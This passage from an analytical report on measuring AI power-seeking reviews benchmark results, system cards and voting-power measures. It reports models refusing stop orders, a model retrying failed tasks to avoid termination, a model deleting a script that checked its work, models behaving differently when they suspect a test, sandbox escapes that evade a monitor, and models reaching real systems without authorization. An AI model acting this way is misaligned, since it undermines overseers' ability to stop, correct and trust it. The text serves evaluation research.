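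Azarm and colleagues attribute some of these acts to hallucination and say that Gemini's rate would have been lower if they had scored hallucination separately. The correction does not solve this problem, because it applies the same false-alarm rate to every model. Gemini's published rate of 5.56 percent corresponds to about 22 of its 24 flagged tasks being genuine. If all 11 flags that people rejected were Gemini's, its rate would be 13/400, or 3.25 percent. Some of the 40 confirmed cases may also have been confusion.

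Claude Opus 4.6's behavior is hard to classify for a different reason. After finishing a task, it sometimes returned to earlier tasks it had failed, and openly stated that it was trying to raise its pass rate above the 70 percent threshold. This fits the definition because it goes beyond the assigned task and aims at avoiding termination, but many employers would want the same from a worker whose job was at risk. In another case, the judge gave Opus half marks for self-preservation because it had briefly considered returning to failed tasks, although it did not do so.

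Confused acts can still be dangerous. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that a model might be very good at narrow technical work such as hacking but poor at judging whether a larger plan makes sense. It could then carry out harmful steps in a plan to gain power, even if the plan had no chance of working. Evaluators would do better to report confused acts separately than to remove them.

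### Refusing a stop order

During some tasks, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert, with a verification code, that ordered it to abandon its work. Several models often refused. The researchers scored these refusals as "resistance to goal modification" and left them out of the power-seeking rates, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. They also describe GPT-5.2's refusals as a signal of self-preservation, one of their five categories.

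Moving these refusals into the power-seeking score changes the results a great deal. The refusal scores are averages from 0 to 1, and the table treats them as the share of alerts each model refused. The last column is the corrected rate plus a tenth of the refusal share, on the assumption that each run of ten tasks includes one alert.

| Model | Corrected rate | Alerts refused | Rate per task with refusals included |
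|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 71% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 3% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 34% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 30% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.28% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0% | 0.0% |

The average rises from 1.4 to 3.4 percent, and Opus moves from third place to first. The change is even larger for someone who mainly wants to know whether a model will stop when told to, because the relevant figure is then the share of alerts refused, which averages 20 percent across the seven models.

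The refusals could reasonably be kept separate, because a model may refuse an order it cannot verify without trying to keep itself running, and some caution about unverified orders is good security. Opus dismissed the alerts as attempts to trick it, because they arrived as ordinary user messages. The researchers had no way to send Claude models a system message partway through a conversation. GPT-5.2 asked for signed credentials. But in an emergency, the operator faces the same problem whatever the reason for the refusal. Repeating the test with a channel that the model accepts as genuine would help to show why the models refused. If the refusals disappeared, the lack of authentication probably caused them.

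The boundary with cheating is similar. The judge assigned each act to only one category, so when GPT-5.2 deleted a script that checked its work, this counted as gaming the tests and not as evading oversight.

### Other tests use other definitions

The *Instrumental Choices* benchmark also counts resource acquisition and resistance to shutdown, but in other recent tests "power-seeking" means quite different things. *Cortex* (2026) includes a test in which a judge scores each of a model's written answers from 1 to 4 according to whether it expresses a desire for power or recognizes the value of having it. This measures attitude, which may differ from behavior. A model could state modest views and still take every password it found, or praise influence in an essay and never exceed its permissions.

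*SafeMCP* (2026) uses a test called PowerSeeking Bench, in which the judge checks whether the agent carried out a specified risky action and whether it had first used a specified tool to gain power. Tying power-seeking to a particular harm makes the scoring clear, but an agent that gained power and never used it for that harm would not meet both conditions. The MACHIAVELLI games count an increase in power whether or not the player needed it to win.

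Anthropic has also tested whether training would reward power-seeking. For the April 2026 risk update, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview examined each of Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards. It scored them on whether gaining resources or influence, or avoiding shutdown, would help a model earn more reward, and on whether they encouraged broad goals in the outside world. No environment scored above 18 out of 100. People checked by hand all the environments that scored above 5 and the 0.3 percent on which the evaluation repeatedly failed. This is useful evidence about one possible source of power-seeking, but an AI system was assessing its own training, and a model may behave in ways that its training did not directly reward.

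The main findings in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, often concern behavior that is related to power-seeking but not the same as it. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that its internal states suggest it is aware of crossing a line. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports an improvement over Sonnet 4.6 on a measure of "self-initiated risky behavior". Both categories could include an agent that seizes access, but also one that deletes a file and gains nothing.

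eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports another result of this kind. In simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behavior. None of these figures is comparable with SysAdmin's 0 to 5.56 percent, because the definitions, the tasks and the pressure on the model all differ.

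Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations in which models affected real systems. The incidents apparently influenced the estimate more than the scores did.

### When the model suspects a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves in much the same way during the test as it does at work. A model that recognizes a test may not. If *a* is the share of test tasks in which the model suspects a test, the evaluator observes

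observed rate = *a* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model suspects a test on 96 percent of test tasks and never takes unneeded access on those, but takes it on 20 percent of the rest. The observed rate would be 0.04 × 0.20, or 0.8 percent. The rate in real use, where the model rarely suspects a test, would be close to 20 percent. Out of 2,800 test tasks, only the 112 on which the model doesn't suspect a test would provide evidence about the rate in real use.

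The 96 percent in the example comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that a prerelease version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in that share of cases. The rest of the example is hypothetical, because considering the possibility doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Other companies' models show the trend too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American ones.

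Azarm and colleagues tried to limit the problem by making their environment realistic and checking the models' stated thoughts for signs that they were aware of being tested. Such checks are becoming less reliable. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports that the model does not always put this awareness into words, and UK AISI's report finds that models can now do more without written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives an example. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. When asked, recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

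Another of UK AISI's experiments shows why evaluators should report refusals and abilities separately. Researchers switched off Mythos 5.2's safeguards and told it to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can do. It refused in 64 percent of its runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16 percent of all its runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. Reporting only that figure would hide both the model's fairly strong reluctance and its large increase in ability over earlier models.

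In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested how much awareness of being evaluated changes a model's behavior. On a task where models tend to cheat, peralice added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The results are tentative and come from a single changed line, but they suggest that a test that worked on one model may give misleading results on the next.

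In 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card gives little indication of whether those choices were safer or riskier than they would otherwise have been.

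A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse than it would in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose worsened them. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

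Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious case. Evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In four incidents, the models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. They may have acted more boldly because they believed they were in a simulation.

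A falling rate of bad behavior is therefore hard to interpret by itself. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been aware of being tested, and either would lead to the same low score. To tell which explanation is right, an evaluator has to run the same task with several different descriptions of its purpose, publish the rate for each, and compare those rates with the rate in ordinary use, as OpenAI has begun to do.

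## Choosing a measure and checking whether it can be gamed

To see how much the choice of measure matters, an evaluator can apply all the measures to the same decision. Consider again the five directors who want to spend $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9 million on automation, and who settle on $5 million if anyone can propose an amendment. Four AI agents would each like the budget to be $10 million, but they hold different positions:

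- The *budget holder* spends $3 million a year on warehouse supplies and has no part in the board's decision. The board still settles on 5.
- The *seat holder* replaces the director who wants 1, and votes for 10. The members now want 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10, so the board settles on 7.
- The *adviser* persuades the middle director to want 6 instead of 5, and the board settles on 6.
- The *drafter* makes the only offer, which the directors must accept or reject. The current budget is 2, so it gets 8.

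The table assumes that the adviser could have moved the middle director by $1 million in either direction. The last row counts budgets in whole millions from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Budget holder | Seat holder | Adviser | Drafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money it controls | $3 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of being pivotal | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in what a director wants | 0 | 0 | $1 million | 0 |
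| Change in the board's budget | 0 | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Width of the range of budgets it could get | 0 | $2 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Budgets the people could still choose together | 11 | 11 | 11 | 2 |

Each of the first three measures gives a nonzero score to only one agent, a different one each time. The drafter changes the budget most but scores zero on all three. The next two measures rank the drafter first and miss the budget holder, whose money could matter a great deal outside the boardroom. The last measure detects only the drafter. Three of the four remaining directors can still pass any budget against the seat holder, although the director who lost her seat has no vote. A test for power-seeking might give all four agents zero if the company assigned them these roles.

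The ranking also depends on the situation. With a current budget of 4, the drafter could get only 6, and the seat holder would change the budget most.

### Two ways to game a measure

An agent can lower its score without losing power. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent loses its authority to place orders, but managers approve whatever it ranks first. Its equally weighted resource score falls from 0.23 to 0.07, but the same suppliers receive the same money.

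An agent can game a measure without intending to deceive, especially if a developer trains it to score well. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. An agent trained to keep a power score low might similarly learn whatever lowers the score, so evaluators should keep their measures out of training.

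A developer can also choose a definition of power that makes an unchanged agent look safe. Every agent in the table scores zero on at least two of the first three measures, so its developer could truthfully publish a zero. Suppose a dangerous agent has a 30 percent chance of getting a reassuring score on any one measure, and the chances are independent. A developer who tries six measures has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one reassuring score to publish.

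Evaluators can check for both problems by changing something that shouldn't affect the score, such as how many names an agent uses, and then recalculating it.

### Splitting one agent into several

Voting indices often change when one voter appears under several names. Researchers call this false-name manipulation. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives the first two columns of figures below for a voter with two votes who splits into two voters with one vote each. The split changes no decision if the two names always vote alike.

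| Voting rule | Shapley–Shubik share | Banzhaf share | Penrose–Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters with 2 votes each; 6 needed | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| The same voters; 5 needed | 1/3 → 1/6 | 1/3 → 1/4 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| One voter with 2 votes, four with 1; 5 needed | 2/5 → 1/3 | 5/17 → 1/3 | 5/16 → 5/16 |

In the first row, everyone must agree both before and after the split. Each of the three voters starts with 1/3, and each of the four names has 1/4 after the split, so the voter with two names ends up with 1/2. In the last row, the same split lowers one share and raises the other.

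The last column adds up the two names' probabilities of being pivotal. Aziz and colleagues prove a counting result that explains why a two-way split never changes this total. The extra voter doubles the number of ways the others can vote, but each case in which the original voter was pivotal also becomes two cases in which one of the names is pivotal.

The total is no longer reliable with three or more names. Suppose an AI agent and a manager must both approve every payment, and the evaluator lists the agent under several names, all of which must approve. Formulas from Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give the agent these totals:

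| Names | Shapley–Shubik | Penrose–Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

With ten names, the agent seems to have nearly all the power on one index and hardly any on the other, although the agent and the manager can still each block any payment.

Aziz and colleagues show that splitting into two names can at most double a voter's share on either index. For splits into any number of names, Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz prove in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* that the combined Shapley–Shubik share of all voters with more than one vote cannot exceed twice their share of the votes. The Banzhaf index has no such limit. In one of their examples, a voter has 3,200 votes, 64,000 others have one each, and a proposal needs half the total. When the others vote at random, the large voter is almost always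 pivotal, so its Banzhaf share is nearly 1. If it split into 3,200 names with one vote each, their combined share would be 1/21.

Most splits matter much less. Gafni and colleagues checked over a billion combinations of small voting rules and splits. The large voters' combined Shapley–Shubik share usually changed little, but in the most extreme cases it fell by nearly half or rose more than twelvefold.

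Finding a split that raises a voter's share can be hard. Aziz and colleagues prove that no method is likely to be fast in every case. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) shows that the problem is probably even harder for the Shapley–Shubik index and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) shows that changing someone's Penrose–Banzhaf measure by removing voters is similarly hard. These results offer little protection in practice, because the calculation is quick when the numbers of votes are moderate, as they are on most committees.

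The remedy is to group names that belong together before calculating anything. Burnat and Davidson developed such a method for markets where people sell training data and are paid according to its measured contribution. Sellers in these markets can earn more by submitting near-copies under several names. In tests on artificial data, a seller who submitted near-copies and exact copies received 1.74 times the honest amount under the ordinary Shapley method, but 0.96 times that amount after grouping.

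Copies are easier to detect than a clean split, in which each name submits different data. Burnat and Davidson point out that detecting a clean split requires other evidence, such as linked accounts or identity checks. With AI agents too, similar answers may reveal copies of one model, but an evaluator needs ownership records or shared credentials to link two different models that work for the same company. Grouping also causes errors if it merges independent agents.

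Other measures can fail this check too:

- *Range of outcomes.* Suppose deleting a firm's backups requires two approvals, and one agent holds both. It has 1 bit of empowerment over the backups. If the evaluator lists it as two agents with one approval each, and tests each while the other does nothing, both score 0 bits.
- *Influence.* If two copies of an adviser give a manager the same advice and either would persuade her, removing one copy changes nothing, so each appears to have no influence.
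- *Agenda control.* The same problem arises if two agents draft the same shortlist.
- *Change in the board's budget.* If the adviser and the drafter are really one agent, the middle director wants 6 and will accept an offer of 10. The budget rises by $5 million, although the two changes in the table add up to only $4 million.

### Holding assets through a third party

A measure of an agent's power should not fall just because the agent's assets are held in someone else's name. Suppose the purchasing agent's $120,000 of monthly spending passes to a contractor that always follows the agent's instructions. An inventory based on account names would no longer count that money as the agent's. The rule of counting whatever an agent can commit without approval would still include it, but the evaluator would need evidence that the contractor never refuses.

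A voting index fails in the same way if a director always votes as an agent recommends. An influence trial can fail because of its comparison group. In the trial of 800 purchasing managers, the effects of the AI's advice and a human consultant's advice differed by only 0.02. If the consultant had been repeating the AI's recommendations, that difference would not have measured the AI's power.

Measures of the power people keep do best here and on the splitting check. They depend on what people can achieve, so it makes no difference how many names an agent uses or who officially owns its assets. But they don't identify who gained the power that people lost.

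### Redescribing the environment

A measure should also give the same result for two equally accurate descriptions of the same situation. With three equally weighted resources, the maintenance agent had a resource score of 0.52 and the purchasing agent had 0.23. Suppose the evaluator replaces the firm's total spending with three bank accounts, each counted as a separate resource, and each agent's share of every account equals its former share of total spending. With five equally weighted resources, the purchasing agent scores higher, 0.34 to 0.33.

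Turner's average over goals has the same weakness, since it rises when an evaluator records two ways of paying for a contract as separate outcomes. Empowerment changes if the evaluator divides outcomes more finely, though not if the evaluator only renames them. A count of changed decisions depends on whether the evaluator treats three $4,000 orders as one decision or three. A rate of power-seeking per task falls if the evaluator divides the same work into smaller tasks.

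Voting indices pass this check. Three owners with 49, 49 and 2 votes who need 51 to win have the same winning coalitions as three owners with one vote each who need two, so their indices are the same. If the evaluator reports the drafter's range in dollars, it also stays at $2 million to $8 million however finely they divide it.

### Enlarging the list of goals

Turner's average and measures of the power people keep both depend on the list of goals. For example, listing each of a manager's four suppliers twice raises her power from 2 bits to 3 on the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

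If the evaluator lists *every* goal twice, all scores rise by exactly 1 bit, so the change from one year to the next stays correct. Enlarging only part of the list is more dangerous, as in the example of the twelve box colors. Besides fixing the list in advance, evaluators should report changes instead of levels. They can also recalculate the change with one group of goals removed at a time. If the result depends on the box colors, it is little evidence of the manager's control over her work.

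Empowerment passes this check because it uses no list of goals, but it can then give a high score to influence that nobody wants, as in the useless switchboard example. Passing the four checks is therefore not enough, and even a score that never changed would pass them all. Goal revelation has a milder form of this problem, since it stayed the same when somebody swapped the manager's two suppliers. Evaluators also need to check that a measure changes when power does.

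### Validating a measure

Before the test, the evaluator should write down the measure, the baseline, any weights or list of goals, the rule for grouping agents, and the score that would cause concern. Someone other than the developer should keep a dated copy. The evaluator can try other measures later, but should report them as additions. These choices can change the results even when nobody is trying to mislead, as with the refused stop orders in Azarm and colleagues' benchmark.

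The next step is to test the measure on planted cases, in which the evaluator has given an agent a known amount of power. On a practice board, for instance, the measure of agenda control should show that the drafter moves the budget from 5 to 8. Some planted cases should be slight and others severe. Thorstad distinguishes seeking some power from seeking enough to disempower humanity, and evaluators cannot make that distinction with a measure that gives the same score to one unneeded password and to control of every backup.

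Azarm and colleagues told a model to seek power in 40 runs, and their judge flagged all of them. The average power-seeking score distinguished these runs much less clearly from runs of the same model under ordinary instructions (0.093 compared with 0.060). Even after flagging all 40, the judge could still miss about 7 percent of similar runs.

Harmless cases are just as important. An adviser whose messages never reach the directors should score zero, and so should an agent that correctly predicts every budget but influences none of them. A measure based on how often the board agrees with an agent would fail the second case, which is Dahl's problem of the chameleon.

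False alarms matter most when dangerous agents are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 agents is dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous agents and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 15 percent of the flagged agents would be dangerous. The evaluator would need a second, more careful test before drawing conclusions about any one agent.

Finally, evaluators can check whether different measures agree. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' random environments, empowerment and goal revelation ranked about 88 percent of pairs of states in the same order, but often ranked different states highest. Overall agreement is therefore a poor reason to trust a measure to identify the most powerful agent.

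Two measures may also agree because they share a flaw, for example if both rely on the same incomplete access log. They can also disagree without either being wrong. The budget holder and the seat holder have different kinds of power, and Tarsney proves that some positions have no ranking that holds for agents with different goals. Averaging the scores would hide such differences, so evaluators should report each score separately and find out why they differ.

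### Which measures suit which danger

| Measure | Tractable? | Faithful? | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources controlled | Yes, within one organization | As an early warning; misses advisers and drafters | Holding assets through others; choosing favorable weights |
| Range of outcomes | Exactly in small models; roughly in a copy of a real system | Includes unused abilities, but can give trivial outcomes as much weight as grave ones | Redividing outcomes; underperforming in tests |
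| Influence over choices | Yes, for one adviser and a common decision | For persuasion; misses votes and control of the options | Choosing a favorable comparison group; using several copies |
| Voting power | Yes, once the evaluator knows the real rule | For formal decisions only | Listing one voter under several names |
| Agenda control | Yes, if a full list of options exists | For filtered choices; misses options nobody listed | Changing what counts as one decision |
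| Power people keep | In small models or trials with assigned goals | Closest to the harm itself, but misses what people can achieve only together | Adding easy goals |
| Power-seeking tests | Yes, for tasks with a clear baseline | For inclination; misses power that people grant | Choosing a generous baseline; behaving differently in tests |

For a sudden takeover, the most useful combination of measures starts with a test of what the agent can achieve in a copy of the real system when evaluators instruct it to pursue harmful goals against resistance. The evaluator should treat all copies of the agent as one agent, since separate tests could miss what they can do together. Testing what people can still achieve while the agent works against them would show whether they could recover. Power-seeking tests add evidence about whether the agent is inclined to seek power, and limits on each resource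 can give a warning during normal use. A low score for inclination should not cancel a high score for ability, because the agent may have recognized the test.

Evaluators need to measure gradual disempowerment repeatedly over years. Their main measure should be how much power people keep, and they should use the same goals each time and include trials with the AI switched off. Measures of voting power and agenda control can show whether people are losing influence over formal decisions. Influence trials need a comparison group of people who do not use the AI. Evaluators should also track what workers or voters can achieve together, because individual scores miss group losses.

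When a small group of people might use AI to gain power over everyone else, an evaluator first needs to sort AI systems by who can change their instructions. The evaluator can then add up the resources, votes and shortlists that each set of systems controls across many organizations. A measure of human power that gives extra weight to the least powerful people would help show whether others are losing power. Power-seeking tests are of little use here because the AI systems may be doing exactly what their owners ask.
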